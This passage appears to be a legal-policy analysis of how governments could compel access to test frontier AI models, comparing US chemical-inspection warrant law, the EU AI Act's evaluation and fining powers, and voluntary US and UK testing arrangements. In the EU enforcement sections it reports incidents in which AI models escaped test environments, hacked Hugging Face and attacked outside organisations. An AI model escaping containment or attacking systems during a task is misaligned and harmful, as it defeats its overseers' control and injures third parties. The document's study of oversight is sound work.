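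*Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) applied the rule to federal inspectors in ordinary workplaces. An official from the workplace safety agency came to inspect an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho that the agency's selection process had picked. The owner, Bill Barlow, turned the official away, and the Court agreed that the agency needed a warrant. The agency could get one by showing that it had chosen the business under a general plan drawn from neutral sources. Item (F) of the chemical affidavit makes this showing, with the OPCW's weighted lottery as the neutral plan.

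The warrant requirement has an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect little privacy from the government. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless search of a Brooklyn junkyard in which police found stolen vehicles, and it set three conditions for such searches. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspection must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit inspectors closely enough to substitute for a warrant.

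Congress could try to classify frontier AI development as a closely regulated industry, but the attempt would be risky. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about police access to hotel guest registers, the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. AI development has no comparable history of regulation. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about a quarry, Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that if a long history were essential, a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. That argument suits frontier AI well, but if the government relied on it and lost, its whole inspection system would rest on an invalid statute.

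*Patel* came 17 years after the chemical statute and may be more useful for AI. Los Angeles required hotels to show their registers to the police on demand, and an operator who refused could go to jail. The Court struck this down because the operator could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing punishment. An administrative subpoena that the hotel could ask a judge to quash would have been enough, even without a warrant.

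An order to provide API access is more like a demand for records than an entry into a building. A national authority could probably issue such an order itself and fine a developer that ignored it, as long as the developer first had a chance to object before a judge. Evaluators would then need a warrant only to enter the premises. The government would not have to apply to a court for every model, but the developer would get a hearing that the chemical statute does not provide, and could use it to delay.

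### The stricter rule for challenge inspections

For a challenge inspection, BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* again gives the owner four hours to consent. If the owner does not consent in that time, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant. The judge needs probable cause to believe that someone has violated or is violating the statute. The government must also give the judge the requesting country's reasons for the inspection and specify the areas, records and samples it wants the inspectors to examine.

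The Senate may have set a higher standard than the Constitution requires. Under *Barlow's*, the government can get an administrative warrant with specific evidence of an existing violation, and courts have sometimes accepted less evidence for this than they would in a criminal case. But the criminal standard was the safer choice, because making a chemical weapon is a serious crime and judges are wary when officials use an administrative warrant to gather evidence for a prosecution.

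Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a foreign government may demand a challenge inspection because of a concern about compliance, but an American judge cannot issue a warrant on a concern alone. The requesting government's best evidence may come from spies or intercepted messages that it does not want to reveal, and the notice to the plant's owner must include "all appropriate evidence or reasons" for the request. If the owner refuses and the evidence is too weak for a warrant, the inspectors cannot enter.

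The convention's Verification Annex, which contains the detailed inspection rules, partly closes this gap. The inspected state must give the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property and searches. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern another way, and it may not use its constitution to hide a violation. With a similar clause in an AI treaty, a judge's refusal of a warrant would not automatically put the United States in breach. Other governments could abuse the same clause, and some have constitutions that are easier to interpret however the government wants.

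If Congress had made undeclared training a crime, investigators might be able to get a criminal warrant for a suspected secret training run. A former employee's statement, combined with records of chip purchases and electricity use, could well amount to probable cause. A foreign government's general suspicion that a company had a better model than it admitted would not be enough.

### The price of refusing

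The U.S. Code makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse or obstruct an inspection "authorized by this chapter". Since the owner has a statutory right to withhold consent, a first refusal can hardly be an offence. The offence must therefore lie in refusing entry after the government returns with a warrant, or in obstructing an inspection after consenting to it.

Congress originally set the maximum civil penalty at $25,000. The maximum is now $48,119 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements* in the eCFR, the official online collection of federal regulations (August 2026 version). Anyone who knowingly commits the offence also risks a criminal fine and up to a year in prison.

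A company that refused inspection for a year would owe at most about $17.6 million in civil penalties. That is a serious sum for a chemical plant but a minor one for a leading AI developer, which might well pay more to keep its model weights away from foreign evaluators. Prison is a stronger threat because executives cannot pass it on to the company.

The civil suit is probably the most effective tool. Under the U.S. Code, federal district courts can stop a violation and compel any action that the statute or the convention requires. A company that disobeys such an order is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose fines large enough to make it comply, regardless of the daily maximum in the inspection rules. An AI statute would need to authorize these court orders even more than it would need a large fine.

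### The limits the United States kept

Three restrictions in the statute narrow what the convention's inspectors can get. The first two protect companies, and the last protects the government.

No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad, a rule that carries out the Senate's condition 18. The restriction is tolerable in chemistry because American laboratories can do the analysis and a sample is only a few grams of a product that the company makes by the tonne. The nearest equivalent in AI is a copy of the model weights, which is the entire product. A ban on exporting it would therefore protect an AI developer more than the existing rule protects a chemical company, and would also force the evaluator to do its deepest testing in the United States.

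Inspectors may not examine research data unless the convention requires it, and the same applies to financial, pricing, sales, patent and personnel data. Chemical inspectors can usually do without a company's research because they are checking what the plant makes and how much. At an AI developer, much of the relevant evidence is research data: training code, experimental results, and records of what the company's staff found when testing the model. If Congress copied the exclusion, a developer could lawfully withhold any of these that the treaty did not expressly require.

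Finally, section 6727 of the U.S. Code allows the president to deny a request to inspect any facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. The convention gives states no such general right. It lets an inspected state protect sensitive installations and unrelated secrets during a challenge inspection, but the inspection still goes ahead. A denial under section 6727 would therefore be lawful under US law but would probably breach the convention. A similar exception for frontier AI could easily block most evaluations, because a government that regards its leading developers as strategic assets could claim that foreign testing of almost any of their models threatens national security.

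Export law, which is not specific to this statute, is a further obstacle. Showing controlled technology to a foreign inspector can be a deemed export, a release to a foreign national that the law treats as an export even inside the United States. Commerce Department rules make an exception for OPCW inspectors on site, but BIS noted in its review that the State Department's rules on military technology do not, so inspectors need specific permission to see that technology. An AI testing statute would need to settle how export law applies to foreign evaluators before they arrive.

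### What happened in practice

BIS hosted 67 inspections between May 2000 and February 2006 and had reached its 100th by January 2009, a pace of roughly a dozen a year. More than 640 American sites had to file declarations in 2006, and 97% were open to inspection. At that pace, an average site would see inspectors about once in 50 years. But the visits were not evenly spread. The OPCW had by then inspected every Schedule 2 site subject to inspection at least once and was turning to Schedule 3 sites.

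The inspections were less of a burden than industry had feared. Companies reported an average cost of about $24,000 per inspection, 55% less than BIS had predicted in 1999. In the first 18 months, American officials and OPCW teams disagreed several times about how much of a site the inspectors could see. They settled this by adding orientation tours and clearer rules about where a plant begins and ends. By 2006, no inspector had taken a sample at an American industrial site.

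The BIS review covers these disputes in some detail but contains no case of a company withholding consent or of BIS going to court for a warrant. Public records do not seem to show one from later years either. If so, the affidavits and penalties have worked as a threat without being used. Owners probably consented because they had little to hide, the visits were short, and a judge would have to grant the warrant anyway, but only the last of these reasons would apply to an AI developer.

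No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, although the United States has publicly accused other parties, including Russia, of violations. The criminal warrant procedure is therefore untested. Governments may have held back because they fear losing face if inspectors find nothing, or facing a retaliatory challenge to their own sites. Both fears would be at least as strong between countries competing in AI.

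### The nuclear variant

In 2006, Congress used the 1998 statute as a model for implementing a second inspection treaty, the Additional Protocol between the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The protocol, in force since 2009, gives nuclear inspectors access to places beyond those that hold declared nuclear material, including private research sites and equipment makers. As under the 1998 statute, owners may refuse entry without giving a reason, and the government may seek an administrative warrant. When the protocol allows notice of two hours or less, officials may enter without consent or a warrant, to the extent the Fourth Amendment permits. The maximum civil penalty is $39,106, according to the eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* (2024).

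The nuclear version has two features that would suit AI. First, it provides for managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets but still let inspectors answer their question. Protecting commercial secrets is an accepted reason to request it. Second, the treaty itself says the United States may keep inspectors away from activities of direct national security significance, and from the places and information connected with them.

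Because the International Atomic Energy Agency accepted this exclusion from the start, using it is not a breach, unlike a presidential denial under the chemical statute. The drawback is that the other party has to agree to the exclusion. The agency lost little by agreeing, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and was not trying to prove that it had none. An AI treaty would aim to test the most capable models, which armed forces and intelligence services are likely to use, so the other parties would probably lose more by accepting a similar exclusion.

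### An affidavit for an AI model

Suppose Congress has passed a testing statute and an international evaluator wants to test one declared model, but the developer refuses to let the evaluator onto its premises. A government lawyer then adapts the affidavit used for chemical inspections.

| Item in the chemical affidavit | Version for an AI model | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Treaty in force | The testing treaty is in force for the United States | Yes |
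| (B) Declared site | The developer has declared this model, whose training exceeded the treaty's size threshold | Yes, for declared models |
| (C) Purpose | To check the declaration and run the tests listed in the treaty's annex | Only if the annex is specific |
| (D) Items and areas | Supervised use of the weights on the developer's machines, and listed training and safety records | Partly |
| (E) Limits on number | No more than one full test of each version, with no national limit | The chemical limits fail |
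| (F) Selection | The treaty requires a test of every model above the threshold before release | Yes, without the lottery |
| (G) Dates | Testing will fall between stated dates, and the developer will keep this version unchanged until it ends | Yes, with the added duty |
| (H) Duration | Testing on the premises will not exceed the treaty's limit, in weeks | The chemical limits fail |

Item (B) works less well for AI models, because a developer can copy a model to another building or country in hours, while a chemical plant stays at one address. The affidavit would have to identify the model as well as the place. The developer's declaration could include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. Evaluators could then check that they had the declared model. The affidavit would not cover a model the developer had never declared,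 so the government would need a criminal warrant.

The purpose in item (C) keeps a chemical search narrow because inspectors check a plant against a list of substances and quantities. No list of dangerous AI abilities is as precise. A judge could hardly tell from a purpose such as "to determine whether the model is safe" where the search should stop. The treaty would need an annex naming the abilities to test for, such as help with making biological weapons, and the kinds of test allowed. It would also need a quick procedure for updating the annex, since tests go out of date. Judges might object if evaluators could rewrite the annex by themselves, because they would then be setting the limits on their own searches.

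Item (D) conflicts with the exclusion of research data and the ban on sending samples abroad. The version in the table complies with the ban because the weights stay on the developer's machines. It can include training and safety records only if the treaty expressly requires them.

The numerical limits in item (E) make sense for hundreds of plants whose processes change slowly. Frontier developers are few, so a national limit of 20 might never apply. Two visits a year per site could be too few for a developer that releases several models in that time. A limit for each version would protect the developer from repeated testing of the same model, but the statute should not let the developer decide when an update is large enough to count as a new version.

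With so few companies, a lottery under item (F) would also be pointless, and the Fourth Amendment does not require random selection. *Camara* accepted inspections of whole areas, and a rule that covers every model above a threshold leaves officials even less room to single out a company they dislike. The warrant's validity depends mostly on item (F), which may be easier to satisfy for AI than for chemicals.

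The time limits in item (H) are too short for evaluating AI models. A team can walk through a plant in 24 hours, but evaluators may need weeks to find out what a model can do with the right tools and prompting. Having foreign staff in a company's offices for that long would seem much more intrusive than an inspection. The obvious remedy is to do most of the testing through API access, under a *Patel*-type order, and to reserve the warrant for a shorter visit to check the weights and records.

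Even with a complete affidavit, a warrant lets officials enter and look but does not by itself oblige the owner to do much for them. Chemical inspections mostly don't need more than that, but AI evaluators would need the developer to load the right version of the model, supply computing power, switch off safeguards for some tests and explain the system. American law is unsettled on how far a court can demand such help without a specific statute. In 2016 the FBI used a 1789 act to obtain a court order requiring Apple to write software for unlocking a dead attacker's phone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI got into the phone another way before any appeals court could rule. Congress would therefore have to write the duty to assist into the testing statute itself and let the government sue to enforce it.

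## The European Commission's power to evaluate AI models

The EU AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), already allows the European Commission to order a private developer to open a model to testing, even if the developer is American or Chinese. The Commission is the EU's executive, a body above the national governments, and it exercises this power through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models.

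The 27 member states agreed in the EU's founding treaties that EU regulations apply directly in all of them, so the AI Act binds developers without any national parliament passing an implementing statute. Article 88 of the Act also gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so no national regulator can enforce them leniently to favor a local company.

### How the Act applies to foreign developers

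Article 2 of the AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that this includes OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU's jurisdiction over them rests on market access alone, but its market has about 450 million people.

The Act calls such a company a provider. It places its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. That is ten times the compute at which the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would ban training. These providers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes a transition period for models that reached the market before 2 August 2025. Under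 the Act, this period lasts until August 2027, but it matters less every month because developers replace frontier models so quickly.

Under article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and must cooperate with the AI Office on request. The Office may address its demands to the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end its mandate and tell the Office why.

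The representative gives the Commission a contact in Europe with a duty to report problems. But that contact may be a law firm or a small subsidiary that does not have the model, and the Act's fines for general-purpose models apply only to providers. The representative can produce documents, but the Commission still needs the developer's cooperation to test the model.

### From documents to the model itself

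The Commission's main powers are in four articles of the Act: *Article 91* on information requests, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines. The Commission publishes all four in its online edition of the Act.

Under article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that a provider must keep, and any other information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about what models can do and how companies trained them.

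Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the information gathered under article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Neither ground requires evidence that the company has done anything wrong. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, but it does not need the Board's approval or a warrant.

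The Act allows access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while evaluators interact with it. The Commission may ask for everything the provider's own employees can use, and more if the evaluation requires it. Its decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline, and may set a minimum connection speed. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

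The implementing regulation requires the provider to ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A connection so slow that testing took a year would be very unlikely to satisfy this rule. The Commission may also order the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which helps keep the test questions secret. An American warrant, by contrast, would let officials enter a building but would not necessarily oblige the developer to help them.

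However, articles 91 to 93 do not let anyone enter a developer's premises. If the developer refuses to give the evaluators access to a model, they cannot go to the data centre and connect to it themselves. The Commission can only fine the developer for refusing.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude some of the best candidates, because the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models often work for the companies that make them. A provider may submit reasoned objections to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's own evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began,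 so the Commission may need the outside help.

### The developer's secrets

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. They must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. Outside experts have the same duties, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

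A developer could use the first of these limits to resist a demand for its weights. The implementing regulation also requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". If the Commission could answer its question through API access, it probably can't demand a copy of the weights. If API access is not enough, the developer could offer to let evaluators work with the weights on the developer's own machines. Some trade agreements also restrict demands for source code.

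Despite this protection, the Commission can disclose a document from its proceedings if it finds an overriding interest in doing so. It must first give the owner a week to object, and may then set a disclosure date at least one more week away. Two weeks is enough time to ask a court for an urgent order, but not to do much more. The Act does not provide for compensation if a secret leaks, so a developer would have to sue the EU under the EU's general liability rules.

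Under article 78, the Commission may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if an agreement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality. This clause would be useful to an international evaluator, although it does not oblige the Commission to share information.

### From refusal to fine

Suppose an American developer had a worldwide turnover of €40 billion last year and sells a frontier model in the EU. The AI Office suspects the company has underestimated the model's hacking ability, and the company refuses to let the Office test it.

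| Stage | What the Commission does | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (optional) | Asks about the company's testing and safeguards | Explain them |
| Information request | States what it wants, why and by when | Answer, or give reasons for needing more time |
| Access decision | Consults the AI Board, then specifies the access and the deadline | Comply, ask for more time or sue |
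| Proceedings | Opens a case and sends its preliminary findings | See the file and reply in up to 50 pages, with at least 21 days to do so |
| Fine | Decides on an amount of up to €1.2 billion | Appeal to the EU courts |

Under article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company the maximum is €1.2 billion, since the €15 million figure matters only when turnover is below €500 million. The Commission can fine a company for failing to give access without showing that the model is dangerous. It must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which is easy if the company has refused in writing.

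The actual fine could be much lower, since the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and whether the fine is proportionate. The maximum is still far more than the roughly $17.6 million in civil penalties a company could owe for refusing an American chemical inspection for a year.

*Recital 169* of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes all Commission decisions under the Act subject to review by the Court of Justice of the European Union. The company could therefore challenge the access decision before any fine. Suing does not automatically suspend the decision, so the deadline for access keeps running unless the judges order a suspension. If the company later appeals against a fine, the judges may cancel, reduce or increase it.

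A fine does not give the evaluators access to the model. An American judge can increase the fines for contempt until a company obeys, but the AI Act has no clear equivalent. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" but neither sets a rate for such payments nor explicitly gives the Commission the power to impose them. The Commission could probably issue a second access decision and fine the company again if it refused, but each round would take months.

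The larger threat is exclusion from the market. Under article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and may also fine a provider that fails to comply. If the company earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, mostly from this model, a year's ban could cost it almost €8 billion in sales.

The article is less clear about whether the Commission can use this power to punish a refusal. The Commission may require measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious concern, and a company that refuses access prevents the evaluation. The clause on withdrawing a model from the market requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could argue that nobody should sell a model in Europe that the Commission has not been able to test. The company would reply that a ban is disproportionate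 when nobody has found anything wrong with the model. The better reading is probably that refusal can justify a ban when the Commission has other evidence of danger.

The Commission may act faster by ordering interim measures under the implementing regulation before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, and the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The provider's refusal to allow an evaluation could support the prima facie finding, but the Commission would have to establish the risk without having tested the model.

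This option is also open to legal challenge. An EU implementing regulation may fill in the details of a law but may not add essential powers to it. Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, and article 101 authorises only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings. Blocking a product before proceedings have opened is hard to describe as either, so the Commission would take a risk by basing its first major case on this power.

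### If the developer leaves the market

Leaving the EU market would not cancel a fine for an earlier refusal. The Commission has five years to impose one, counted from the day a continuing refusal ends. Every request or other investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, and the period is paused while a court considers the case. Once the fine is final, the Commission has another five years to enforce it.

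A fine is easy to enforce while the company has bank accounts, offices or other assets in the EU, because the EU treaties require national authorities to enforce the Commission's fines. If the company no longer has assets there, the Commission would need help from foreign courts, and American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' fines. The unpaid fine would then be a problem for the company mainly if it wanted to return to the EU.

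The Commission has less power over the model itself. It cannot withdraw a model that is no longer on sale. It might still want access to check whether the company complied while the model was available, but the Act does not make clear whether it can demand this. It could not demand access on that basis to a new model that the company never offered in Europe. Article 2 covers some foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but the evaluation power applies to general-purpose models and their providers rather than to systems. If the company had published the model's weights, the Commission could not recall the copies.

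A developer's departure would also hurt the EU, because European businesses would lose a tool that their competitors elsewhere could still buy. If several leading developers threatened to leave together, the Commission might well settle for less access than the law allows.

### The first requests

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Before then, the AI Office relied on voluntary talks with developers. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission had wanted access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that a spokesperson promised to secure it, "if needed", once the powers began. The Commission still calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not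 enough.

News reports date the first information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to either August or October, apparently because they treat two rounds of requests as one. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission did not name the recipients (Nemko Digital, *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*). It confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not say whether either was among them (Kurs, *More than 30 AI companies were covered*).

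The later round of requests concerned particular incidents. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews published its report on 14 October, and Bloomberg's sources also date these requests to October, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The requests about the hacking incidents were therefore probably sent in October, although either company may also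 have received one in August.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

Judging by that statement, the Commission had not begun an article 92 evaluation of either company's models by early December, and no public report describes an evaluation of any other company's models. An evaluation to check compliance would have been premature, because the Commission must first conclude that the information it has gathered is insufficient. It could evaluate a model sooner on the ground of systemic risk. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, but the notice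 on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page does not mention a qualified alert.

A formal investigation is the procedure that leads to a fine, and it would not by itself open a model to testing. The Commission may use its powers under articles 91 to 93 before or after an investigation starts. A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic for poor security would show that the Commission can punish a foreign developer under the Act, but not whether the Commission can make an unwilling one open its model.

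### Models that are not yet on the market

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may fail because article 2 of the AI Act exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release on the market. According to Euronews, both incidents took place during testing, before the models were on the EU market.

The Commission accepts part of this objection. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an official told Euronews the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its testing environment and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

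Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports that legal experts question how far the powers extend.

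The critics' reading fits the text of the Act better than the official's argument does. The exemption ends when a company places a model on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A model that breaks into a European customer's account affects the market, but nobody has supplied it to anyone. The Act excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, but its definition describes a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose.

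The Commission can also argue that at least one duty can begin before release, because providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is more convincing than the virus comparison, especially for a model that the company has since released. The Commission could then ask what the company had learned in testing and how it responded.

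The Commission may also be unable to fine OpenAI for the incident itself, because it happened before the power to fine took effect on 2 August, and EU law does not normally allow penalties for conduct that could not be fined when it occurred. The Commission would be safer relying on failures that continued after that date, or on misleading answers to its requests.

The courts will probably have to settle the dispute. Stan reported in August that the Commission could evaluate models before release, but if Scannell reads the exemption correctly, the Commission cannot require this. Its power would begin only when a developer decides to sell a model, and might never cover a model that a company kept for its own research. Most of the draft AI treaties, by contrast, would involve evaluators or inspectors during training or before release.

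### Why rival states could not simply copy this system

Most of the Commission's strength comes from the EU's institutions. The member states gave up the relevant powers long ago, so they do not negotiate over each inspection. The Commission writes the detailed procedure, requests access, evaluates the model and imposes the fine, and a single court makes the final ruling on whether it acted lawfully. The United States and China would be very unlikely to give one international body all these functions, or to accept a common court that could increase a fine on their leading developers.

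The Commission is also not a neutral evaluator, because it works for the EU and most of the companies it is likely to test are foreign. The Scientific Panel is more international. It has at most three members from any country and includes citizens of both the United States and China. But its members serve in a personal capacity, and their governments have no right to see what they learn. If the Commission tested an American model and found it safe, the Chinese government would have only the EU's statement to rely on.

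Market access suits the EU's purpose of keeping products in its own market safe. It would suit rival states less well, because they would worry at least as much about models that nobody sells, such as those built for an army or used secretly in a company's own research. The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU also supports a broader plan, led by Finland and Norway and joined by 20 other governments, to create an international organisation that would watch over AI safety. The US government opposes such international regulation. But the organisation might be able to use the Commission's powers without a treaty that places new duties on developers, because article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts. The implementing regulation refers to an expert's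 ownership, management and personnel, so an expert can apparently be an organisation. The Commission could appoint the international body to evaluate a model sold in Europe, and the developer would face a fine for refusing it access. The body would have to protect the developer's secrets, though, and could share them with its member states only if the Commission and the Act's confidentiality rules allowed it.

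## Testing by company consent in the United States and Britain

American and British officials have been testing frontier models before release since 2024 because the companies let them, but they have no power to order a developer to open its models to testing. The European Commission has that power, though no public report shows it using it yet.

### What the American developers agreed to

The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. These gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and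 xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI policy.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Consent has given officials more access than a warrant alone would. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

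The weakness of the arrangement is that it depends on the companies' consent. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* describes the agreements as voluntary commitments that a company can leave at any time. CAISI cannot issue subpoenas, go to court for access or delay a release. A developer that found its own model dangerous could decline to submit it and release it anyway. Outsiders also have little means of judging the 40 evaluations because, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

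CAISI can test a model without anyone's consent once its weights are public, as it has done with Chinese models from DeepSeek. But by then it is too late for a test to affect the model's release.

### Britain's institute and its missing powers

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also depends on the companies' cooperation, and nearly all the developers it tests are foreign. In May 2024, Wired-Gov quoted the chair of a House of Commons committee as saying that the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had produced an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute. The committee found that some had not done so, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, and asked the next government to name them publicly, which was the only penalty available.

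According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the Labour government elected that July planned binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models and a statute putting the institute on a permanent legal footing. The statute was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so it might have made the institute permanent without giving it any right of access. By July 2025 the emphasis had changed. When asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and she did not promise the powers (Clark, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, contained no separate AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no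 AI bill*, 2026).

The institute's access to models improved without a law requiring it. In May 2026, a minister told Parliament that the institute had worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including with Anthropic on Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). But the institute may need more than the companies' agreement. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models and mentioned prior work with the developers "and the US Government".

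Britain has since taken an early step towards legislation. On 19 October 2026, the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the amendment as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. A foreign developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the narrower purpose of finding out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring, with further regulations and consultation to follow.

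The narrower account is the safer guide to what developers must do now. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British law. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Even if the amendment is read broadly, the bill would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. If that limit applied to test results, Britain could not pass them to an international evaluator that reported to China.

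### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which put early government access on a more formal basis. The order gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models".

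The order told officials to design a voluntary framework with the developers within 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. News reports often wrongly described this as 30 days before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order doesn't limit how long a model may stay with the trusted partners, or even require that it ever be released to the public.

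Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any authority to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The disclaimer has limited effect because it applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

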